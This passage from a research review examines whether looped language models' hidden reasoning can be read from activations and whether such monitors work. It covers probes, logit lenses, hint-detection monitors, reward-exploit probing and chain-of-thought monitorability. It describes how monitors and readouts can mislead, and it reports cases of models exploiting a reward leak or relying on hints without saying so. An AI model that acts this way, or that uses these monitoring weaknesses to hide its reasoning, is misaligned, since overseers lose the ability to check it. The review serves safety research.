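A settled loop still changes the state within each pass. Suppose the block has layers *B*₁ to *B*₄ and a full pass returns the state *X* to *X*. After the first layer, the state is *Y* = *B*₁(*X*), which may be far from *X*. Running *B*₂, *B*₃, *B*₄ and then *B*₁ again brings it back to *Y*. Each layer's output therefore has its own fixed point, and the state repeats the same cycle on every pass. Blayney and colleagues also prove that a layer's attention pattern can change between passes by at most a constant times the change in its input, so the attention settles when the state does.

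A few tokens do something else, such as orbiting between several states. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens did this, or 0.14% with a long system prompt. With the long prompt, 2.8% of the problems had at least one such token. Blayney and colleagues set the thresholds for these counts by eye and advise caution about the exact figures.

Blayney and colleagues then looked at what happens within one cycle. In ordinary transformers, researchers distinguish rough "stages of inference". Some layers, often early ones, mix information between positions, middle layers build representations useful for classifying the text, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. The team tracked the mixing by measuring the entropy of the attention weights, scaled so that 0 means all attention is on one token and 1 means it is spread evenly.

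The stages repeat in every pass. Ouro's profile over one pass closely resembles that of a whole Llama model, even though Ouro was trained as a loop from the start. The retrofitted models keep the stages of the models they came from, with the prelude and coda handling the first and last stages and the loop repeating the middle. Huginn's mixing profile doesn't resemble that of any of the ordinary models compared with it. The proposed explanation is that Huginn's repeated normalisation suppresses the very large activations that normally produce the stages.

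Ouro has no coda, so its last layers have to prepare a prediction on every pass. On every pass after the first, the early layers convert the state back into a form the middle layers can use. An analyst who unrolled Ouro without knowing this might look for a purpose in each conversion.

These findings support describing the block once, but stages are a coarse description, and two passes in the same stage can retrieve different facts. Blayney and colleagues compared attention patterns directly over eight passes and found that each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* likewise found no heads that changed roles across passes in the eight models it examined, although in some models the heads shared a small drift.

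The same paper also has an example of one layer behaving very differently from pass to pass. For prompts with a passage that stated the answer to a question outright, it measured how much attention the last token paid to the answer in the last layer of the loop. On the first pass, no model paid the answer more attention than it would get if attention were spread evenly. By the third pass, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer had grown 16-fold, to about twice the even level. Patching that layer on the first pass would probably have missed its role in finding the answer.

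Some designs encourage differences between passes. In *SpiralFormer* (2026), the passes process the text at different resolutions, and the attention heads specialise by pass more clearly than in a plain looped model trained for comparison. An analyst can't assume from shared weights alone that all looped models repeat their work to the same extent.

### When the cycle doesn't settle

Ouro's drift has limited effects over the four passes used in training. When Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro for many more passes, its stages moved away from their trained pattern, while the retrofitted Llama's stages remained stable. A description of Ouro's block at pass 4 may therefore be wrong at pass 40.

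Model size may matter too. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* counts a token as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter as large as its first. Over six passes, 10–19% of tokens settled in Ouro-1.4B, compared with 93–96% in Ouro-2.6B. In the three models that receive the input again on every pass, 98–100% settled. This test is weaker than measuring the distance to a fixed point over 128 passes, so it doesn't show that Ouro-2.6B would settle completely.

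Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights to find what makes a loop settle. When they fed the input back in on every pass, the models reached fixed points with most arrangements of the normalisation steps, though not with Ouro's. No arrangement was stable without this repeated input.

Blayney and colleagues also trained 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae, replacing the matrix that carries the old state forward with a single number, ρ. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the stages at up to 128 passes stayed close to those at pass 16. With ρ = 1, the stages drifted, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. Since only ρ differed, this is fairly strong evidence that developers can design the block to behave more consistently, at least in a small model. The researchers leave open whether a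 loop that settles is also better at reasoning.

### Repetition without shared weights

The repeated pattern also appears in models without loops. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared looped models with "depth-grown" ones, which start training with few layers and gain more by duplicating their middle layers. The copies begin with identical weights and then change independently, so the finished model has no loop in its code.

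They analysed four models based on a 1.7-billion-parameter design, each with an effective depth of 24 layers:

| Model | Distinct layers | How it reaches 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | Each layer runs once |
| Depth-grown | 24 | Each layer runs once, after duplication during training |
| Fully looped | 4 | Four layers run six times |
| Looped in the middle | 12 | Four layers, then four layers run four times, then four layers |

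In the grown model and both looped ones, attention's contribution rose and fell in a four-layer cycle. In the grown model and the one looped in the middle, one layer in every four also drew directly on most of the layers before it. The ordinary model showed no such four-layer pattern.

Kapl and colleagues then swapped layers in the middle of each network. Swapping just one layer hurt the fully looped model much more than the others at predicting the last word of a passage and finding a variable's value. The model looped only in the middle tolerated swaps about as well as the grown and ordinary models. In the fully looped model, the same four layers have to process the input, do the intermediate work and prepare the prediction, so each may depend more on its place in the sequence. This result fits the picture of layers with definite positions in a cycle. The damage from a swap therefore also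 depends on whether the model has a separate prelude and coda.

The grown model could run as a loop without being trained to. Repeating a four-layer block in its middle improved its accuracy on a task that involved copying words, at most doubling it. Most of the gain came from the first repeat, and more than two repeats often reduced accuracy. The ordinary model rarely benefited from repeating a block.

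A similar problem arises in decompilation when a compiler has unrolled a loop. The machine code contains several near-copies of the loop body and no back edge, so the analyst has to notice that the copies do the same job. This is harder in a grown network, because its copies started out identical but no longer are. Circuit analysts may therefore need to look for loops in some ordinary transformers too, where the code doesn't show their location.

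### Why a settled loop can mislead

Suppose two models each make 32 passes on the box puzzle. One looks up a single box on each of the first five passes, while the other builds tables of longer jumps and finishes on the third pass. Both then hold the answer. From pass 6 onwards, nothing changes in either model, so the attention patterns stay constant and skipping a pass has no effect. If an analyst averaged measurements over all 32 passes, both models would seem to repeat a single circuit, and the analyst would learn almost nothing about how either one found the answer.

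Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Once a loop has reached a fixed point, researchers can't learn what it did earlier by skipping later passes, comparing their activations or building attribution graphs from them. They have to measure the early passes, while the state is still changing.

They demonstrated it on 64 small looped models, all of which were perfect on inputs of the lengths used in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from zero to 100%. In the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one pass at a time never changed a correct answer. How similar one pass was to the next was only weakly related to which models handled longer inputs.

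This weakens some of the evidence for repeated circuits in large models. Huginn and Parcae settle quickly, so we would expect similar attention on their late passes whatever they did earlier. The repeated stages are stronger evidence, because Blayney and colleagues see them from the early passes on, and also in Ouro, which never settles. But the stages don't show whether the loop is carrying out successive steps of an algorithm or making smaller and smaller corrections to a first guess.

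### When shared weights produce a reusable step

Zhang and colleagues looked for successive steps in a harder version of the box puzzle. The input is a list of permutations, and the model has to give their running product at every position. For each position, they recorded the pass after which the answer stopped changing.

In the models that learned the task, the correct answers spread from left to right at a steady speed. The speed depended on how many passes the models had for a list of *n* permutations during training. For permutations of four items, the median speeds were:

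| Passes allowed in training | Positions solved per pass |
|---|---|
| 2*n* | 0.51 |
| *n* | 1.00 |
| *n*/2 | 2.00 |
| *n*/4 | 4.00 |

Training thus produced models just fast enough to finish within the passes they had. For a list of 32 permutations, a model with *n*/2 passes has 16, and it solves two more positions on each pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need only a few rounds of doubling for the same list, but these models worked through it in order, even when Zhang and colleagues supplied the position information that the doubling method needs.

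They used patching to check that the moving front was part of the computation. They replaced the state at one position on one pass with a state from elsewhere, ran the remaining passes, and recorded which answers changed. In all 72 combinations they tried, only answers at later positions changed. Once the front had passed a position, patching an earlier position no longer changed its answer. The boundary between positions that patching could still change and those it could not moved at the speed they had measured separately.

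Patching one component at a time showed that nearly all the damage that spread between positions came from attention in the first of the block's two layers. Attention in the second layer contributed almost nothing. This is a circuit result for a loop because it identifies the component, the pass and the effect. It also shows that the block repeatedly uses this attention layer to bring earlier results forward.

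Corrupting results that the front had already passed had a surprising effect. In three of the four models tested this way, the damage was almost total and permanent. The fourth repaired the result within one pass, so the average damage was only 2%. A looped model may use a value and then compute it again, so a patch that has no effect is weaker evidence than usual that the model doesn't use the patched value.

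Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a reusable step. With a set of 60 permutations of five items, only eight of 22 runs trained from scratch learned to chain them, though the runs differed only in their random starting weights. With all 120 permutations, no model learned under the usual schedule, but all ten runs succeeded when the models first learned to combine just two permutations. Both sets are in the same complexity class, so the obstacle was probably the size of the multiplication table the block had to learn.

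Sharing layer weights did help, however. Zhang and colleagues built models with the same effective depth and parameter count but different numbers of distinct sets of layer weights. On the set of 60, models with three or more sets failed to learn the task at all, while those with fewer sets learned it but were still poor on lists of 64.

### The box puzzle in a trained loop

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on almost exactly the puzzle used here. The prompt lists 16 nodes in shuffled order, each pointing to another so that they form one cycle, and asks which node comes *H* hops after a given start, with *H* up to 15. The models were given no labels for the nodes in between, so any representation of those nodes that the researchers found inside the network would have been learned without direct supervision.

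They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to identify a node from the state vector at a particular layer. In models with a four-layer block and eight passes, the nodes became readable one after another, like steps on a staircase. The pace depended on the number of passes available. For questions with eight hops:

| Layers in the block × passes | Pace of the walk |
|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | About one hop per pass in two of three models, finishing by pass 12 |
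| 4 × 8 | Roughly one hop per pass, with a slow first hop and two hops in a later pass |
| 8 × 4 | Several hops in a single pass |

So a pass is not always one step of the algorithm. An analyst who assumed it was would describe the 2 × 16 models roughly correctly but miss most of the steps in the 8 × 4 models.

Sesodia and colleagues also trained ordinary 32-layer models, which had eight times as many parameters as the 4 × 8 loop. At one learning rate, all five looped models solved the task and none of the ordinary ones did. At a lower rate, four of the five ordinary models solved it too, so the looped models' advantage was mainly that training found a solution more easily. The ordinary models also appeared to solve the task differently. On four-hop questions, the probes found almost nothing beyond the starting node in the first 25 layers, then found all the remaining nodes between layers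 26 and 30. The looped models' solution would be easier to turn into a short program.

A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so the researchers tested the staircase by patching. They took two prompts with the same cycle but different starting nodes and copied the state from the first prompt's run into the second's, at the position where the answer begins and the one just before it. In two of three 4 × 8 models, copying the state after the second pass always made the second run give the first prompt's answer. In the third model, this only happened from the sixth pass on. The loop was therefore continuing whichever walk its state contained.

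The results were less clear in a second test, where the prompts had the same starting node but different cycles. If the state held just the current node and the number of hops left, like `x` and `i` in the program, the loop should have continued from the copied node along the new cycle. Only one of five models did this, and none of the 2 × 16 models did. In most of them, the state must contain something more than those two values, or store them in a form that only works with the original cycle. The extra information could be sections of the cycle copied from the prompt.

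The 2 × 16 models also learned when to stop walking. The loop always ran for 16 passes, but questions required between one and 15 hops. In an eight-hop question, no further node became readable after the eighth hop. This resembles the end command in Giannou and colleagues' hand-built computer, which jumps to itself until the outer loop finishes. The block receives a different learned vector on each pass, which helps by giving it access to a pass counter. The probes don't identify which components end the walk.

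### How much of a trained loop has anyone recovered?

Whether reuse makes a model easier to explain depends on the comparison. The loop has a clear advantage at equal depth, because an ordinary model as deep as Ouro-1.4B would have four times as many sets of weights to understand. If each layer does have one job in the cycle, an analyst can study it on one pass and check the result on the others. But a looped model has as many weights to explain as an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, and more interactions between them.

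The three parts that a decompiler recovers from a program are a useful test of progress so far:

| | Decompiled program | Large looped models | Small models trained on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Rewritten as readable statements | Boundaries known, broad stages identified | Work per pass measured, one key attention layer located |
| Carried state | Listed variable by variable | Location known, contents mostly unknown | Some contents identified and moved between runs |
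| Exit rule | Read from the test in the code | Known from the surrounding software | Passes needed can be predicted, internal stopping mechanism unknown |

The source code of a looped transformer specifies which layers repeat, so the boundaries of the loop body are already known. Finding those boundaries is the hardest part of decompiling a program. The remaining step is the equivalent of turning machine instructions into `x = p[x]`, and none of these studies has done that for a trained block. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They measure the speed, locate an attention layer and map which results depend on which, but they don't explain how the weights multiply two permutations.

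Sesodia and colleagues showed that the carried state encodes the path through the cycle and that the model uses this information. A phi instruction in a program, however, accounts for everything that changes from one pass to the next. A successful probe finds only one thing in the state, and the failed transfers between cycles suggest that the rest matters too.

The exit rule is partly solved. The fixed count or gate is in the code, and Zhang and colleagues can predict how many passes a list needs by dividing its length by the model's speed. Stopping at the predicted number gave nearly the same accuracy as the best count found by trying many. But this is a rule the analyst applies. A model that finishes early and holds its answer also has a second exit rule in its weights, which nobody in these studies has traced.

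Both sets of experiments used models of at most about 26 million parameters, trained on tasks where every intermediate result has a known right answer. Huginn and Ouro are more than 50 times larger, and ordinary text seldom provides known intermediate results to look for. Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that a staircase would form in a model trained on ordinary text.

The method in *DifFRACT* (2026) might help. It traces circuits in image generators, which also run one network many times. It replaces feed-forward blocks with transcoders, simpler networks that predict a block's output from its input using a small number of active features. Each transcoder also receives the current step number, so one set of features can describe how the same weights behave differently at different steps. Zhang and colleagues report that nobody has yet extended this method to looped transformers. They think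 researchers should first establish what the early passes do, because a graph traced after the loop has settled would miss the same things as their other measurements.

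## Can the hidden steps be read from the activations?

Researchers can sometimes read what a hidden step has produced without knowing which components produced it. In the box puzzle, this would mean reading a 2 from the vector after the third pass. If this worked reliably, people could monitor latent reasoning much as they now monitor written reasoning.

### Ways to read a vector

The quickest method is the logit lens, which puts an intermediate vector *s* through the model's own output layer, as if the computation had ended there:

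scores = norm(*s*) × *W*

The matrix *W* normally turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vector stores the 2 in the form the model uses to write "2", that token will score near the top, but the lens will miss a 2 stored in any other form.

In Huginn, the coda sits between the repeated block and the output layer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* therefore also uses a variant called the coda lens:

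scores = norm(coda(norm(*s*))) × *W*

At the end of a pass, the coda lens gives essentially the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped there.

A linear probe can find values stored in other forms, because the researcher trains it on vectors labelled with the values they might contain. But a probe can also pick up patterns unrelated to the model's reasoning, so researchers add controls. Sesodia and colleagues trained a second probe on shuffled labels and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's, counting a node as readable if the difference was at least 0.5. They also probed an untrained model. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses a different control. Its models had to work out the weights of a linear function from examples, and the control probe was trained with those weights always set to 1, so it could learn only the statistics of the input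 numbers.

A verbaliser, such as SIM-CoT's extra decoder, is a network trained to turn a vector into text. Its output is the easiest to read, but a decoder trained on thousands of solutions can produce a plausible step even when the vector contains little information.

Lenses, probes and verbalisers show only that a researcher can extract a value. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change the vector, usually by activation patching, and see whether the answer changes.

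### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested whether Huginn works through arithmetic one step at a time. The researchers gave it questions such as 2 × 3 + 1, told it to answer immediately, and ran it for 16 passes. If it worked in steps, the 6 should become readable before the 7.

The readings depended heavily on the layer and the lens. With the logit lens, the first three layers of the core often gave numbers, while the fourth gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse". With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens from the fourth layer were numbers, but almost none from the first two were. The fourth layer's output has to work as input to both the coda and the start of the next pass, which may explain why it looks so different. A researcher using only one lens could easily have dismissed a readable layer as meaningless.

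Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly. The main test used 67 of those it got right, all with a one-digit answer and a different one-digit intermediate result. Both digits rose in the ranking of likely tokens within the first few passes, and on average the final answer stayed above the intermediate result. In most examples the two swapped places at around the sixth pass. Huginn might have been using the intermediate result to revise its answer, but the paper leaves this open and concludes that there is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

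The test could produce both false positives and false negatives. The comparison token was the word "the", but a model predicting a number will raise the scores of all the digits, so an unrelated digit would have been a better comparison. The researchers also read only the last position in the prompt, so they could have missed a 6 stored at an earlier one. They acknowledge that hidden steps might exist in a form their tools can't detect.

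The accuracy figures suggest that any such steps rarely lead Huginn to a correct answer. Without written reasoning, it solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with four passes, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it solved 24.9% under strict scoring of the answer's format and 38.1% under looser scoring.

### A more hopeful reading of the same model

In *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project for the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, von Busch used the same two lenses on Huginn and concluded, more optimistically, that latent reasoning may be easier to interpret than people feared. In one example, when Huginn was about to write the third digit of 732 + 359 = 1,091, the coda lens gave "0" as the most likely token up to pass 22 and "9" from pass 23 onwards. In another, the most likely answer to a logic question settled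 on the correct "False" as the passes continued.

The two studies' findings differ mainly because they looked for different things. The BlueDot project followed the model's answer as it improved, while the earlier study looked for an intermediate result before the answer. A model could change its guess from 0 to 9 without passing through any step a person would recognise. If Huginn had simply been slow to carry the 1 from 2 + 9, its earlier guess would have been 8, not 0.

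The BlueDot result is also less surprising because the coda lens gives the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped at a given pass. The example therefore shows that Huginn would have been wrong with 16 passes and right with 32. This is useful, but a user could learn it by running the model once with each number of passes. The project also relied on a few chosen examples and did not alter any vectors to see whether the answer changed.

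### Do extra passes make Ouro more readable?

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, tested whether looping helps a model put into words what its activations already contain. They asked Ouro to judge whether answers were safe and whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They also trained linear probes, on 16,000 labelled examples for each task, to make the same judgements from activations four-fifths of the way through the layers.

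As the number of passes rose from one to eight, Ouro's own judgements generally improved and the probes slowly got worse. The gap between them therefore narrowed partly because the activations became harder for the probes to read. This doesn't prove that Ouro lost the information, because a linear probe can also lose accuracy when information changes form. Half of the settings also went beyond the four passes used in Ouro's training.

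In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues added vectors representing 50 concepts to Ouro's activations during a chosen pass and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It identified the concept better only when they added the vector during the final pass. They conclude that Ouro doesn't keep track of its own states throughout the loop. The result could also have occurred because later passes overwrote or weakened the earlier injections.

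Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that some information becomes easier to read over the first few passes. A probe on layer 8 picked the best of several finished answers 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% for guessing. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because their probes read vectors near the end of the stack, while layer 8's output on the first pass has been through only eight layers.

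Kirin also used a probe to predict, before Ouro had stated an answer, whether it would get the question right. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, the probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

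Much of this result has simpler explanations than hidden reasoning. On a second set of questions, simple features such as question difficulty, combined with token confidence, did about as well as the probe. The probe did more than recognise hard questions, since when it scored a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it rated the correct one higher 74% of the time. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well overall, so much of the information was also in the words. Pushing Ouro's activations in the directions the probe used did not improve its answers in any of Kirin's attempts.

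An earlier version of this test used everything before the line marked "final answer". Kirin found that 56% of the answers in one set stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been reading the conclusion instead of predicting it.

### Ouro's claim to be more faithful

Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's reasoning traces align with its final outputs better than written chains of thought do. These traces are the states after successive passes, decoded through the output layer. They call a reasoning process faithful if its steps are correct and changing a step changes the answer. But they write that they can't manipulate Ouro's latent process, so they instead test whether the answer changes from pass to pass.

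Zhu and colleagues asked Ouro whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. Its answers after the second and third passes agreed on 551 pairs, and its answers after the second and fourth agreed on only 361. Probes on the state at the end of one pass did not reliably predict the answer after the next. By contrast, a probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons in writing, predicted its eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99. They take this to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected Qwen's answer, whereas Ouro's extra passes helped determine its answer.

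The test measures how often Ouro changes its answer, which is different from faithfulness. A model that picked "yes" or "no" at random after each pass would give matching answers about half the time and look faithful by this measure. Agreement of 36% is lower still. One simple explanation would be a change in Ouro's default answer, for example if it mostly answered "yes" after the second pass and "no" after the fourth.

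The decoded traces also contain little reasoning. Ouro's training loss rewards every pass for predicting the right next token. On the box puzzle, this pushes each pass towards the answer, "3", and gives no reward for showing 4, 7, 2 and 8 along the way. The readout accurately shows what Ouro would have answered at each point, but not how it computed that answer.

The same paper proposes drafting a reply from an early pass and screening the draft for safety before the user sees anything, on the assumption that early predictions are close to the final ones. The Quora result casts doubt on that assumption, because on those questions a screen after the second pass would have checked an answer that the fourth pass reversed in 64% of cases.

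### Decoding continuous thoughts

The information researchers can find in a continuous thought depends on the task. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* reports that disturbing Coconut's thoughts had little effect on its reasoning, and that the thoughts looked disordered compared with the model's token vectors. When the training data contained superficial shortcuts, the thoughts tended to pick them up. The paper concludes that the thoughts mostly serve as placeholders.

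*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, tested Coconut and CODI and found that both could give the same answers to logic questions without any thoughts. Aswal and colleagues similarly found that removing Coconut's thoughts hardly affected its performance on ProsQA but badly damaged its arithmetic. When a model doesn't need its thoughts for a task, decoding them is unlikely to reveal how it reached its answer, however clear the decoded words are.

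Reading the hidden steps works better for arithmetic. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) report in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* that Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered part of the intermediate calculations in both models with the logit lens. They also cite patching experiments showing that CODI's thoughts can store intermediate results. CODI may be unusually easy to read because it learns from its own written reasoning. Training a model only on whether its answers were right would do less to keep its thoughts close to words.

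Trained decoders can also produce nonsense. One problem in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments concerned 600 newspapers, of which 198 went to one district and 209 to another. SIM-CoT's decoder gave steps such as "1980-198=1710", which is wrong and unrelated to the problem. The model answered 193, which is correct but was also suggested in the prompt. On another problem, about savings on ice cream and milk, the decoder gave the two right steps but repeated the second five times. A reader who didn't already know the solution would have trouble telling which output to trust.

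### Monitoring written and latent reasoning side by side

Ferreira and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reading a chain of thought and reading activations. They trained four versions of Llama-3.2-1B: one that answers directly, one that writes out its reasoning, and two latent reasoning models, CODI and SIM-CoT. The models answered GSM8K problems and multiple-choice questions from ECQA, a test of common sense.

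Each model was given every question twice, once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020" and once without. The monitor had to detect, from the hinted run alone, whether the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The hints were always correct. With wrong hints, a monitor could have caught nearly every case by checking whether the answer matched the hint, since the models rarely gave those wrong answers without it.

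The hint lowered the released CODI model's GSM8K accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%, so there was no useful reliance on hints to detect. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four models to use hints and saved versions that relied on them to different degrees. They compared monitors that read text, words decoded from the thoughts, or activations at the answer. The text monitors in the table are language models trained on labelled examples, and the scores are AUROCs. SVAMP and SIQA are similar tests that the monitors had not been trained on.

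| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Answer and logit-lens words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
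| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and logit-lens words | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and trained decoder's text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

(The GSM8K and ECQA columns come from subtracting the reported change in score from the score on the new test, so they may be off by 0.01.)

On GSM8K, probes on the latent models' activations did almost as well as a monitor reading written reasoning, and words from the logit lens also came close. The written reasoning was useful because it often contradicted the answer. In one case, the model correctly calculated 80 and then answered 60. Among answers changed by the hint, 79% contradicted the last calculation, compared with 4% of the other answers.

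Written reasoning helped much less on ECQA, where the corresponding figures were 26% and 7%, because a model can find a plausible reason for almost any option. When Ferreira and colleagues paired the hint-driven answers with reasoning from unrelated questions, so that the two contradicted each other, the text monitor's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. SIM-CoT's decoder didn't help on these questions because it decoded nearly every thought as the same uninformative phrase about "people".

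Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitoring depends more on the task and on access to the activations than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. That seems right for this behaviour. But on the model with no reasoning steps, the probe still scored 0.91 on GSM8K and 0.94 on ECQA, so it can evidently detect the hint's influence at the answer without reading any reasoning. A monitor can also use the question's difficulty, because if a problem is too hard for the model and the answer matches the hint, the hint was probably responsible.

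Probes trained only on the reasoning positions are more relevant to hidden steps. On GSM8K, these probes generally beat a monitor that read logit-lens words for the two latent models, while the text monitor mostly did better for written reasoning. Scores on ECQA were generally lower. The thoughts therefore carried some information about the hint, but detecting it doesn't reveal the steps in between.

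SIM-CoT's probe did worse on new questions, falling from 0.78 on ECQA to 0.53 on SIQA, which is close to chance. The study covers only one small base model and one kind of hint, and the researchers had to train the models to rely on that hint. They did not test looped models or models trained to evade the monitor.

### A perfect score from the input alone

In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima shows how a probe can succeed without reading any hidden reasoning. She used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent-depth model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward, which a model could exploit instead of doing the task properly. She then trained linear probes on the state after each pass, and all of them scored an AUROC of 1.0.

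This result doesn't show that monitoring inside the loop works, because the probes could succeed by detecting the leak itself. Probes on the model before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, although that model had not yet been trained on the leak. So did probes on the input vectors, before any pass had run. A single yes-or-no feature recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The loop added nothing to what a monitor could learn from the input.

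A tiny model and a leak in the input made this experiment an especially easy case for the controls, so it doesn't show that probing a loop is useless. Fatima expects probes at different depths to be informative for some other kinds of exploit. She proposes that every such study include a baseline that reads only the input.

Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the problem, because a probe trained on random labels would have failed and made the real probe's perfect score look even more convincing. The untrained-model control used by Sesodia and colleagues might have caught it, because leaked information can remain readable after passing through random layers. Studies that probe a hidden state for the effects of a backdoor or a hint also need this check, since the trigger is usually in the prompt.

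### What a successful readout proves

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that both successful and failed probes can mislead in larger models. Merin made ten copies of each mathematics question that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between the resulting vectors must come from that digit. At the last token of the prompt in Ouro-1.4B, a probe that could compare the ten copies identified the digit 92–97% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary probe, which saw one question at a time and was tested on new kinds of question, identified it only 15–23% of the time.

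The ordinary probe had therefore missed a digit that was there. A probe can also fail because it was used on the wrong part of a model. In *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), probes on a recurrent model's thought vectors could barely distinguish valid solutions from ones with an altered answer, and their AUROC fell from 0.549 on the first pass to 0.525 on the last. The paper attributes this to the model's design, which prevents the thought vectors from attending to individual words in the text.

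The prompt also leaves traces that can look like results the model computed. When Merin added a sentence containing an irrelevant colour word, the comparison of copies identified the colour 99–100% of the time at the end of the prompt. If a vector contains traces of 3 and 5, a probe may compute 8 from them even if the model never added them.

To test for a real calculation, Merin gave Ouro-1.4B problems of the form *a* + *b* − *c*, where it never writes down *a* + *b*. Merin first removed the variation that separate copies of the inputs, or the answer, could explain. The remaining variation contained a trace of the sum, which explained only 0.6% of it. When the wording changed so that the problem required *a* − *b*, the trace of *a* − *b* became stronger, which suggests that the state reflects the operation as well as the numbers. But on these problems Ouro could also have found the answer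 first and then added *c* back.

Whether Ouro uses the sum is also unresolved, according to Merin. Replacing that part of the vector with the corresponding part from another problem changed the digit Ouro wrote in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement and 91% for replacing the answer itself. The experiment does show that researchers can intervene on Ouro's latent process, which the original faithfulness test lacked.

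A much clearer example comes from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer. Merin asked it for the capital of the country containing a given city, so it had to identify the country without writing it down. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country 92–100% of the time from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the entire vector there had no effect on the answer in any layer tested up to layer 20. The model instead used the country information at the city's name, where it was also readable. Replacing the vector there with one from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82–84% of cases.

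Even if a value is in the right place and researchers can read it, the next pass may not be able to use it in that form. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped model that had to combine two facts. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct linking item a probability of almost 1, even for new combinations, but the second pass sometimes failed to complete the chain. Replacing the vector with the ordinary token vector for that item improved the result.

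For the box puzzle, the evidence builds up like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The vector after pass 3 contains a 2 | A readout that beats one trained on shuffled labels |
| The model worked out the 2 | The readout also beats anything recoverable from the prompt, and changes correctly when a slip on the route changes |
| The next lookup uses the 2 | Replacing it with a 5 makes the walk continue from box 5 |
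| The model did nothing else of importance | None of these methods can show this |

The last row matters most for safety monitoring. A person reading a chain of thought can notice a plan they had not thought to look for. Logit lenses give only single tokens, probes need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect, and causal tests need a specific value to replace. Of these methods, only a verbaliser could in principle make this possible, but SIM-CoT's decoder was unreliable even on school mathematics.

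## Do looped models write less revealing chains of thought?

A looped model can still write out its reasoning, but extra passes could make that text less informative. The model might do more of its reasoning between tokens and have less need to write it down, which would weaken Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument for reading the chain of thought. Or it might write as much as before but leave out something that affected its answer.

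In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) mainly tested whether models that were given a useful hint acknowledged it in their written reasoning. One experiment varied the loop count of a single model, and another compared a looped model with non-looped models.

### The monitorability score

The eight tasks come from MonitorBench, a benchmark for chain-of-thought monitoring. Each task uses a hint, called a cue. In five tasks (Logic, Science, Engineering, Health and Safety), the cue is the correct answer, which the user offers as a guess. In the other three (Law Judgment, Knowledge and Preference), the cue is an added fact that the model should take into account. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, acts as the monitor and flags a chain of thought only if the text mentions the cue and openly uses it to reach the answer. On Logic,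 two OpenAI models also judged the texts, and all three judges agreed more than 90% of the time.

Some right answers have nothing to do with the cue, because the model would have found them anyway. The score allows for this:

- effect = P(right with the cue) − P(right without it)
- share due to the cue = effect ÷ P(right with the cue)
- score = P(flag, when the cue is present and the answer is right) ÷ share due to the cue, with a maximum of 1

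Suppose a model tries a long version of the box puzzle four times without a cue and gets it right once. With the user's guess in the prompt as a cue, it gets all four right. The effect is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the share of right answers due to the cue is 0.75 ÷ 1 = 0.75, so the monitor should flag at least three of the four. If it flags only two, the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 67%. If it flags three or four, the score is 100%, because the score is capped there.

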